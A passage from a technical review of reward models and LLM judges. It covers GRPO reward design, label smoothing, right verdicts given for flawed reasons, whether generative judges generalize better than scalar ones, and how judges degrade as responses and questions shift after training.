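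Doubling every reward or adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. With doubled rewards, the six right verdicts would earn 2 each, the mean would be 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages would still be +0.58 and −1.73. Chen and colleagues gave +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0.

This casts doubt on Whitehouse and colleagues' conclusion that adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts made their judge slightly worse. Its score fell by 6.3 points on one benchmark and rose by 2.9 on another. But if unreadable outputs earn the same reward as wrong verdicts, both versions of the reward have only two values and so give the same advantages. In that case the two judges had equivalent training, and the differences in score are ordinary variation between runs. The 6.3-point fall amounts to only 13 of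 that benchmark's 205 pairs.

Their comparison with DPO is more informative because four of them had used DPO in an earlier project, with the same 22,000 pairs and the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On PPE, the untrained model scored 55.5%, the DPO judge 54.1% and the GRPO judge 59.8%. At 70 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with the DPO judge at 67.9% and the GRPO judge at 69.6%.

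### A bonus that cancelled out

Raychev and colleagues wanted their judges to give the same verdict whichever response in a pair came first, so they added a bonus to the GRPO reward. The judge wrote eight arguments for each order. Each correct verdict earned 1, plus another 1 if the majority verdict was correct in both orders.

Suppose six of eight verdicts are right in one order and five of eight in the other. Both majorities are right, so the bonus applies, and each of the six right verdicts in the first group earns 2 instead of 1, while the two wrong ones still earn 0. This doubles every reward in the group, so the advantages remain +0.58 for the right verdicts and −1.73 for the wrong ones. The judge therefore gets the same update with or without the bonus, apart from a negligible effect of a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero.

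Raychev and colleagues explain this and don't credit the bonus with any of their judges' improvement. It would be easy to miss in practice, because the average reward goes up as the judge becomes more consistent, so the training curves look as if the bonus is working.

Whitehouse and colleagues' order reward was instead 1 only when the judge was right in both orders and 0 otherwise, so a right verdict could get 0. Suppose each argument in one order is paired with one in the other, and two of the six right verdicts are paired with wrong ones. The group now has four 1s and four 0s. The four consistent right verdicts have an advantage of +1, while the two inconsistent ones have −1, the same as the wrong verdicts.

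This reward made the judge more consistent but no better at finding the right answer. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share on which its verdict changed when the order was swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Its accuracy in a single order was 59.2% before training with this reward and 58.4% after.

### Four recipes on one model

Raychev and colleagues also compared several training recipes on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The judge had to pick the better of two stories people posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt.

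| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The test had 1,000 pairs, so the 0.7-point gain from STaR is well within chance, in line with what Mahan and colleagues found. GRPO's advantage is far too large to be chance, but it took a while to appear. In another run with the same model, accuracy rose from 59.7% to only 64.5%, about where distillation ended up, in the first 100 steps, and then to 82.3% by step 300. Each step used 16 prompts with eight arguments each, so the judge had written 38,400 arguments by step 300.

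The smaller judges' accuracies measure agreement with a larger model, not with people. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on story pairs labelled by Reddit votes, then used its verdicts as labels for the smaller judges. The large judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. If the two judges' errors were independent, a small judge that agreed with the large one 83.2% of the time would agree with the votes only about 69% of the time. A model's verdicts are likely to be more regular than people's, so they are likely to be easier for a smaller model of the same family to learn.

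Distillation looks more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it. Chen and colleagues tested the combination with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning alone (GRPO) raised this to 89.5%. Also prompting the judge to sort the tasks and write rubrics during training raised the score to 90.8%, and distilling arguments before this training raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is "insufficient". That seems harsh, since it produced two-thirds of the total gain. Distillation also made training steadier. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

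It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from reasoning itself. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges trained with GRPO beat answer-only judges trained with SFT at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though the ranking often reversed when the judges were used to train policies. Chen and colleagues' full recipe averaged 81.2% across three benchmarks, versus 77.4% for SFT on the answer letter alone. Both comparisons changed the training method along with the output format, so either could explain the gains.

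### Learning from unlabelled responses

Labels are expensive, but a language model can write any number of unlabelled responses. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on these, without preference labels. It gives the model a prompt and trains it to write two different responses, one after the other. This is meant to teach the model how responses to the same prompt can vary. *GRAM* then trains the model on labelled pairs to output "A" or "B" for the preferred response.

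The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 on the correct letter, the model aims for 1 − ε, with ε on the other letter. Let d be the logit for the correct letter minus the logit for the other. The loss is:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(d) − ε × log σ(−d)

Since log σ(−d) equals log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to:

loss = −log σ(d) + ε × d

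The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty that grows with the gap between the two logits, so the sum is a regularised Bradley-Terry loss. Without the penalty, the model can always reduce its loss on a correctly judged pair by becoming more confident. With ε at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues chose, the loss is lowest when the correct letter has a probability of 0.9 (d = log 9, or about 2.2), and it rises if the model becomes more confident than that.

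Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, extended the approach to reasoning judges. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to justify the label on a preference pair, using 40,500 pairs with human-written explanations. This model then wrote justifications for a million labelled pairs, and they trained the judge on these. They followed this with three rounds of training, each on 500,000 unlabelled pairs. In each round, the judge chose a winner for each pair, the other model justified the choice, and they trained the judge on the result. To limit the spread of errors, they took a majority vote over several verdicts and dropped pairs on which the judge had low confidence.

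They also filtered out generic justifications. They scored each candidate by dividing its log-probability given the pair and label by the absolute value of its log-probability without that context, and preferred higher scores. A justification with log-probabilities of −50 and −100 scores −0.5, while one with −50 and −55 scores −0.91. The second scores lower because it is nearly as likely without the responses as with them, so it probably contains little specific to them.

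Both teams compared their judges with ordinary scalar and generative models that they trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same labelled pairs.

| Judge and test | Scalar | Generative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, held-out pairs from the training source | 69.3% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| GRAM, RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| GRAM-R², RM-Bench | 76.0% | 79.2% | 85.7% |
| GRAM-R², JudgeBench | 74.4% | 76.9% | 81.0% |

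GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than the scalar model on RewardBench and 5.1 points higher than the generative one. Label smoothing without the first stage raised the generative model's score only from 80.0% to 80.7%, so most of the gain depends on the unlabelled responses. These responses help more when they resemble the ones the model will later judge. In a test on judging summaries, with 5,000 labelled pairs, the model scored 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% with a first stage that left out summaries, and 74.7% with one that used only summaries.

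GRAM-R² scored 9.7 points higher on RM-Bench than the scalar model and 6.5 points higher than the generative one. It is harder to tell where these gains came from, because GRAM-R² also had 1.5 million more pairs, a reasoning format, and arguments from a larger model that had learned from human explanations.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Apart from GRAM-R²'s use of human explanations, these methods use the label only to check or justify a verdict. In maths, a correct final answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. But a judge that can only guess between two responses will still be right about half the time, so about four of its eight arguments will end in the correct verdict. GRPO will then give those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although the arguments had nothing to do with the result.

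Much of this noise averages out over many pairs. But if the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer, arguments based on detail will lead to the preferred response more often than not, and training will reinforce those arguments even on pairs where they make no sense.

Chen and colleagues print an example to show their judge's strengths, but it also shows the problem. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and the judge correctly prefers the second list. One reason it gives is that the first list includes vision loss, which it says is not typical. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so this reason is weak at best, but the judge would still have earned the full reward.

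*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judges reach the right verdict but give flawed criticisms of the responses. It compares each judge's criticisms with human ones from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explained their choices. The criticisms were flawed in 26.10% of right verdicts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' judge. On maths problems, right answers with flawed working were very rare.

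Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons, including those of its own criticisms. It extracted the main points from the human's and the judge's criticisms and measured their overlap. On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, this method identified good and bad criticisms with 91.8% accuracy, whereas asking Gemini directly whether a criticism was sound gave 73.5%. But the overlap only measures whether the judge gave the same reasons as one set of people. A judge that gave a good reason those people didn't mention would count as flawed, so the true rates of flawed judges may be lower.

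To fix this, the paper includes the overlap in the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus λ of up to 1 if the overlap is above one half. Suppose λ is 1 and three of the six right verdicts in a group of eight have good reasons. The rewards are three 2s, three 1s and two 0s. The advantages are +1.12 for right verdicts with good reasons, −0.16 for right verdicts with bad reasons, and −1.44 for wrong verdicts. Training therefore makes right verdicts with bad reasons slightly less likely instead of more likely. This bonus doesn't cancel, because it applies to only some of the right verdicts in a group.

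Few datasets include human explanations, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the judge's criticisms. MetaRM learns from HelpSteer3 and supplies the bonus for the other pairs in the 164,000-pair training set. The researchers have to keep updating it during training because a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the judge's writing changes. Using the bonus only for pairs with human explanations was worse than not using it at all.

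With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points, and made each training step take 26% longer. The effect was larger when the judge was used to choose among solutions to programming problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, solved 77.1% of the problems on its own. When a judge picked the best of eight attempts, the share solved was 75.0% if the judge had trained only on verdicts and 86.0% if it had also learned from human explanations.

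## Do generative judges cope better than scalar models with unfamiliar data?

The claim that generative judges cope better with unfamiliar data dates to 2024, when Mahan and colleagues found that theirs matched a scalar model on familiar data and beat it on a new benchmark. Later evidence supports a narrower claim. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help on unfamiliar problems with checkable answers, but on general benchmarks, scalar models with better training data have matched or beaten much larger generative judges.

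### The experiments behind the claim

Mahan and colleagues built all their models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the starting model can't explain the differences between them. In one experiment, they trained the models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, whose four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the scalar model, the answer-only judge and the reasoning judge trained with DPO all scored 73% to 74%. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the answer-only judge scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower than both. Much of the reasoning judge's lead came from the safety questions, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. If the four categories count equally, that gap makes a difference of 2.3 points in the overall score. In the other three categories, the answer-only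 judge did about as well as the reasoning judge.

The other experiment used UltraInteract's maths, coding and logic problems and produced a much larger gap.

| Model | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Answer-only judge | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning judge, trained with DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

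Oddly, the scalar model scored well below 50%, which is about what a model that had learned nothing useful would score. It must have learned to favor some feature that marks the better answer in UltraInteract and the worse answer in RewardBench. In the abstract, the generative judges beat scalar models by 10 to 45% on unfamiliar data. If the 45% is the gap in percentage points on these questions, the scalar model scored about 42%.

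The reasoning judge's gain was also confined to reasoning. On RewardBench's other three categories, the untrained judge did best, with 78.0%, and the trained one scored 75.0%. With all four categories weighted equally, a 10.6-point gain on reasoning and a 3-point loss on the others raise the overall score by only 0.4 points.

### What the votes contributed

The reasoning judges' scores above come from majority votes over 32 samples. With a single sample, the reasoning judge trained on UltraFeedback scored between 78.3% and 79.2% on RewardBench, depending on the training round. The answer-only judge scored 78.9%, so the reasoning judge's overall lead over it came from voting.

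Voting improved this judge's results by 3.8 points on RewardBench and 1.6 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. It helped the judge trained on UltraInteract about equally on both.

Voting is an advantage of generative judges, because a scalar model gives the same score every time. But writing 32 arguments takes far more compute than one pass through a scalar model. With the same compute, the developer could use a much larger scalar model. Mahan and colleagues tested only the 8-billion-parameter size.

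### Learning to judge or forgetting less

The untrained reasoning judge already did well on RewardBench. The paper gives two scores for it, 75.2% and 77.8%, so training on UltraFeedback added roughly four to seven points. After training on UltraInteract, the answer-only judge did worse on reasoning questions than the untrained model did when allowed to reason.

The reasoning judge may therefore have generalized well partly because it kept abilities that Llama already had, while the other models lost them as they specialized. If so, a generative judge should have an advantage only on tasks the original model can already judge. However, some of what the reasoning judge learned did transfer, since it scored 87.2% on reasoning questions, well above the untrained judge's 76.6%.

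It is also unclear how unfamiliar RewardBench was, because Llama's original training data may have included similar or identical prompts. Malik and colleagues note that most reward model benchmarks reuse prompts from widely used evaluations, and they list RewardBench as having no unseen prompts. A judge that still generates text can probably draw on what Llama learned from such material more easily than a model with a new output layer can.

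RewardBench also wasn't harder than the familiar data. The models trained on UltraFeedback scored 73% to 74% on UltraFeedback itself, and both generative judges scored higher on RewardBench, probably because its pairs are more clear-cut. Results from one benchmark of this kind, with one base model, can't establish how generative judges behave on unfamiliar data in general.

### Borrowed reasoning

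A reasoning judge can also generalize badly. The successful judges trained on arguments they had written themselves. Mahan and colleagues trained others on arguments that a model wrote after seeing the right answer, and these judges became worse at RewardBench as they got better at the training task:

| Round of training | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 68.6% |
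| 2 | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 58.2% |

The final judge was slightly more accurate than the DPO judge on UltraInteract but far less accurate than the untrained model on RewardBench. Over the three rounds of training on UltraFeedback, RewardBench accuracy fell from 75.8% to 69.5%.

Arguments from GPT-4 also transferred poorly. A judge trained on them throughout scored 70.5% on RewardBench. Another judge trained on them only in the first round and then on its own successful arguments, and its score recovered from 69.6% to 78.3%.

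Mahan and colleagues again tentatively suggest that the borrowed arguments were too unlike the small model's own. The model could learn to imitate them on familiar prompts, but on new ones it produced arguments unlike those it had trained on.

One of their own results fits it poorly. When the first round's arguments came from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model of the same family, the judge scored 77.1% on RewardBench. After two more rounds of training on its own arguments, which should have helped, its score fell to 63.4%.

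The training settings may also explain the results of the judges that learned from arguments written to justify a known answer. Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was twenty times that of the scalar and answer-only models. Such large updates could have damaged the judges' general abilities regardless of what the arguments contained.

### Later comparisons on the same base model

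Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and an ordinary generative judge from the same base model on the same pairs, which is the cleanest way to compare the two. The generative judge scored 2.5 points lower than the scalar model on held-out pairs but 5.9 points higher on RewardBench. This agrees with the 2024 result.

*RRC* used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its generative judge clearly beat the scalar model on two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, the training pairs came with human explanations, which the judge could learn from but a scalar model cannot use.

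The judge's lead mostly disappeared when the researchers used the two models to train policies. They used the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward, but once the judge has written an argument, that probability is a poor measure of how much better one response is than the other.

Rewarding each of the policy's responses for the number of comparisons it won against the others raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 35.8% to 41.3%. A judge that ranks unfamiliar responses well can therefore still be a poor source of rewards if the developer uses a bad method to convert its verdicts into rewards.

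Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, compared the two types on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They measured how well each model ranked responses with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

On held-out data from the training sources, the scalar model scored 0.673 and the generative judge 0.588, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Without ties, those scores would mean that the models ordered 84% and 79% of pairs correctly, respectively. The scalar model led in all five areas: general instructions, maths, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead judges.

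This comparison uses in-distribution data, so it doesn't contradict the claim about unfamiliar data, but it does show that a generative judge's flexibility can come with lower accuracy on familiar data. Part of the loss comes from how the judge expresses its verdict. When Lee and colleagues added a scalar layer that took the judge's reasoning as input, the layer ranked responses much better than the judge's written scores did.

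They then trained the reasoning and the scalar layer together, rewarding arguments that helped the layer predict the right ranking. This hybrid scored 0.712 on the held-out data, and they report that it also beat both ordinary types on out-of-distribution tests. If that result holds up, developers don't have to choose between written reasoning and a numerical score.

### Outside the training subjects

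Newer training methods have raised judges' accuracy a lot on the subjects they train on, but much less elsewhere. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained separate judges for maths, code and safety, then used them to teach a single judge all three subjects. They compared this judge with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined data, about 74,000 pairs.

The new method raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on 16 tests in the three training subjects from 63.1% to 76.1%, while ordinary training raised it to 72.7%. On RM-Bench's chat questions, which were outside those subjects, the new method's gain was much smaller, from 59.4% to 61.0%, and ordinary training lowered accuracy slightly, to 58.1%.

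The results on writing were mixed. In a test where the best response has to beat every alternative, the new judge scored 52.3% on creative writing and 52.7% on professional content, 5.3 and 6.8 points higher than the ordinarily trained judge. But when comparing two pieces of creative writing, the new judge scored 65.0%, lower than the ordinarily trained judge's 67.7%.

Training on maths data alone shows more clearly how far improvements can carry over. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 96.4% in maths and from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% in safety. Careful checking of steps helps with both maths and code, while a safety question may depend on whether the chatbot should answer at all. Mahan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern after training on UltraInteract, with a large gain on reasoning and a three-point loss elsewhere.

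Su and colleagues compared only generative judges in these tests, so a scalar model might have done better or worse. But their results suggest that writing out its reasoning doesn't always let a judge apply its skills to a new subject.

### Predicting success

The strongest evidence that generative models gain a larger advantage over scalar models on unfamiliar data comes from a related task. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) studies critics, models that read a partial solution to a problem and estimate the chance that the policy will finish it correctly. A scalar critic outputs the estimate directly. The paper's generative critic reasons first, then writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program divides by ten.

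The generative and scalar models were both trained on maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, then tested on questions increasingly different from those problems. The error in the table is the average squared difference between a model's estimate of the policy's success rate and the actual rate. For example, an estimate of 0.6 for a true rate of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04.

| Test questions | Scalar critic's error | Generative critic's error | Reduction |
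|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training source) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic had smaller errors on every set, and its relative advantage was about twice as large or more on the unfamiliar ones. The increase was not steady, though, and the largest absolute reduction in error, 0.05, was on MATH500, which Shan and colleagues consider only mildly different from the training data. Both critics had smaller errors on AIME than on the training source, perhaps because the policy rarely solves such hard problems, so a low estimate is usually close.

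The generative critic also had help from its prompt, which included the policy's size and average success rate. The scalar critic had to infer these from its training examples. Without this information, the generative critic's error on the training source rose from 0.051 to 0.058, which would be about 13% lower than the scalar critic's error.

Shan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that reasoning should help. A scalar critic must compute its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. A generative critic can write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

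The experiments fit this account. Increasing the size of scalar critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did little to reduce their errors, while generative critics improved with size. The generative critic was also better at choosing the most promising next step. Given eight candidates, it chose correctly 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the scalar critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

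However, these critics predict success rather than preference. Extra checking can make their estimates more accurate because a solution is either right or wrong, but it is less obviously useful for deciding which of two poems people would like. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* likewise makes its claim about generalization for generative process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. Later writers who apply the claim to preference judges in general go beyond this evidence.

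### Scalar models with better data

A scalar model's weakness on unfamiliar data may also come from its training pairs. When the pairs are more varied and fewer are mislabeled, shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer are less reliable for predicting which answer is labeled better.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced scalar models trained on SynPref-40M, a large preference dataset that people and AI systems curated together. The 8-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, nearly matching the 71.0% of an earlier scalar model with 27 billion. The best of the new models also averaged higher than the prompted judges and trained generative models in the comparison.

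Those models differ in their base models as well as their data, but RewardBench 2 allows a closer comparison. The scalar model at the top of Malik and colleagues' rankings, with 84.1%, is the new family's version based on Llama 3.1 8B. An older Skywork scalar model with a base model of the same family and size scored 73.1%. That eleven-point difference is larger than the gap Wang and colleagues found between the generative and scalar models on RewardBench.

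The newer scalar model also beat two trained generative judges with 70 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 80.5% and 82.1%. Its lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not extend to maths, where Gemini scored 89.8% to its 77.6%, but it was better at spotting off-topic answers, by 98.4% to 80.5%. Scalar models also lead on RMGAP, a benchmark in which users have different preferences.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own scalar models on two preference datasets. An earlier Skywork dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, while Tulu helped most with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score for every base model. So a scalar model's accuracy on new prompts, much like a generative judge's, depends on whether its training pairs cover the relevant skill.

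### A competition on disputed answers

High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a scalar model will do well on other unfamiliar data. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the cases where those models disagreed most. They took 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, rewrote them to make them less familiar, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.

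They rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two models, A and B, the size of their disagreement about two responses is:

|(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

If A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the disagreement is (0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.2. The researchers kept the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 possible pairings, then asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better in each of the 450 cases.

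The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. The table shows the seven competitors that also appear in Malik and colleagues' published rankings.

| Scalar model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
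| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |

The model that leads RewardBench 2 came last of the ten, choosing correctly in 24.9% of comparisons. The test includes only comparisons on which two models disagree, so one of them must be wrong, and the average across all ten was 49.9%. The 24.9% therefore doesn't measure the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but being wrong in three-quarters of these disagreements is still a bad result for a model that looked like the best available.

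Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can overestimate how robust a model is. The ranking was stable when they repeated the competition with different prompts and responses. Claude also seems to have judged the disputed pairs reasonably well. On 200 of them, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

But at least one example from the competition is open to dispute. Two answers to a question about a lemming jumping off a cliff both explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer, and the referee preferred the fuller one. The paper treats the Skywork model's choice as a failure caused by length bias, but some readers would also prefer the shorter answer.

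The rescaling may matter too. If a model gives a few responses extreme scores, rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The method will then mostly select pairs that the rival model scores far apart, which the rival is more likely to rank correctly.

Luo and colleagues also trained a scalar model further on 4,500 of the disputed pairs, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. The model gained 4.5 points on maths but lost 5.4 on staying on topic.

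All ten competing models output scores directly, so the competition doesn't compare scalar models with generative ones. But the referee was Claude, prompted to act as a generative judge, and it agreed closely with people on pairs on which the scalar models disagreed. This is weak evidence for generative judges in general, because Claude is a large commercial model and the researchers selected the pairs to expose errors in the scalar models, not in Claude. A fairer comparison would include small generative judges as competitors and add the pairs on which they disagree most.

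## What happens when the responses or questions change after training?

A developer may train a judge once and use it for months, while new chatbots come out and users ask new questions. The judge can also change the responses it has to assess, because a policy that learns from its verdicts starts to write differently. Most benchmarks change the questions and the responses together, but *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) changes them separately.

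### Separating the questions from the responses

Singh and colleagues gave competition-style maths problems to nine chat models and sampled 20 answers per problem from each model. Four weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five stronger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. The stronger models are generally newer, so their answers represent the responses a judge will have to evaluate after its training.

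Each preference pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't do well just by recognising a better model's style. The older and newer responses answered the same questions, and no judge received answers written by its own base model.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B as judges, using arguments written by GPT-4o. The three training recipes were SFT on arguments with the right verdict, DPO on right and wrong arguments, and a combination of the two losses. They trained each model with each recipe twice, once on older responses and once on newer ones, which gave 18 judges.

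A judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Before training, Llama scored 30.8% on older responses and 27.8% on newer ones, barely better than guessing.

### Newer and older responses

Write A(old, new) for the accuracy of a judge that trained on older responses and is tested on newer ones. Singh and colleagues define four measures:

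FutureProof = A(old, new) − A(old, old)

RefreshAdvantage = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

BackCompatibility = A(new, old) − A(old, old)

CompatibilityShift = A(new, old) − A(new, new)

For example, Mistral 24B trained on older responses with the combined recipe scored 71.4% on older responses and 65.2% on newer ones, a FutureProof score of −6.2. The version trained on newer responses scored 71.1% on newer ones, 5.9 points above the first version (its RefreshAdvantage). On older responses it scored 68.5%, which is 2.9 points below the first version (a BackCompatibility of −2.9) and 2.6 points below its own score on newer ones (a CompatibilityShift of −2.6).

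The table gives the results for all nine combinations of model and recipe, on questions the judges had not trained on.

| Measure | What it compares | Range, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | An old judge on newer and older responses | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A retrained judge and an old one, on newer responses | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
| BackCompatibility | A retrained judge and an old one, on older responses | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |
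| CompatibilityShift | A retrained judge on older and newer responses | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 |

Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a single difference of one or two points could be due to chance. But all nine judges did worse on newer responses and improved with retraining.

Judges trained on older responses lost an average of 3.6 points on newer ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges don't generalise reliably to newer responses. But the untrained models lost almost as much, between 2.7 and 4.7 points, with an average of 3.5. The newer pairs were probably just harder, perhaps because a stronger model's wrong answers contain fewer obvious mistakes.

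Subtracting the untrained models' scores shows how much the judges gained from each kind of training.

| Responses used in training | Average gain on older responses | Average gain on newer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 19.4 points | 19.3 points |
| Newer | 18.3 points | 23.3 points |

Training the judges on older responses improved their accuracy as much on newer responses as on older ones, but training on newer responses would have added another four points on the newer ones. Retraining on newer responses lowered accuracy on older ones by only about one point, so a developer who can afford to retrain has little reason not to.

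The gain from retraining averaged 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with the two combined. The training method often mattered more than the age of the data. For example, Mistral 24B trained on older responses scored 46.6% on newer ones after SFT and 65.4% after DPO.

The changes were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges trained on older responses lost an average of 0.9 points on newer ones, and retraining added 2.7 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the shift matters less for questions that depend on knowledge than for difficult maths.

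All these pairs have a right answer, and the newer responses come from more capable models. The results therefore don't cover cases where a new chatbot is no more capable but writes in a different style, or where people's preferences decide which response is better.

### Continuing to train an old judge

Training the old judge further on newer responses takes less compute than starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, training for three passes through the older responses and then one pass through the newer ones. The table shows accuracy on newer responses to unseen questions.

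| Model | Older responses only | Older, then newer | Newer responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The accuracies Singh and colleagues report don't support their claim that continued training nearly removes the advantage of starting again for the two Mistral models. The continued judges were still about four points less accurate than the judges trained only on newer responses, and only Llama had clearly improved.

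A second version of the experiment used a smaller β in the DPO loss, which let the judges move further from their starting point. Ministral's accuracy on newer responses to its training questions rose from 55.6% to 60.4%, but on unseen questions it fell from 54.9% to 53.1%. Mistral 24B gained 1.6 points on its training questions and lost 3.0 on unseen ones. With the smaller β, these two judges seem to have learned more about particular questions than about judging newer responses.

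### New questions

Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new responses to its training questions and on new responses to unseen questions. The judges averaged 4.9 points lower on the unseen questions. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral 24B with the combined recipe. Only one of the 18 judges did better on the unseen questions, and the improvement was slight.

Here the untrained models had an average gap of only 0.3 points, so the unseen questions were no harder and the drop came from training. A judge that remembers the answer to a maths problem can pick the right response without checking the working. The average drop was 6.7 points for Mistral 24B, the largest judge, and about 4 for each of the two smaller models, which would make sense if larger models remember more answers.

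A test that reuses training questions will therefore make a judge look better than it is, even if every response is new. The same effect can help a developer who already knows which prompts a policy will be trained on, since they can train the judge on those prompts first. The effect may be weaker for requests such as poems, which have no single answer to remember.

### Translated prompts and responses

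In an earlier experiment, changes in the responses did more harm than changes in the prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small scalar model on pairs of summaries. The model had trained on English summaries, and the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

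| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its chosen responses an 80% chance of winning, it is right 80% of the time. On translated responses, the scalar model's accuracy fell, but its confidence did not fall enough to match, so its scores were little help in detecting the additional mistakes.

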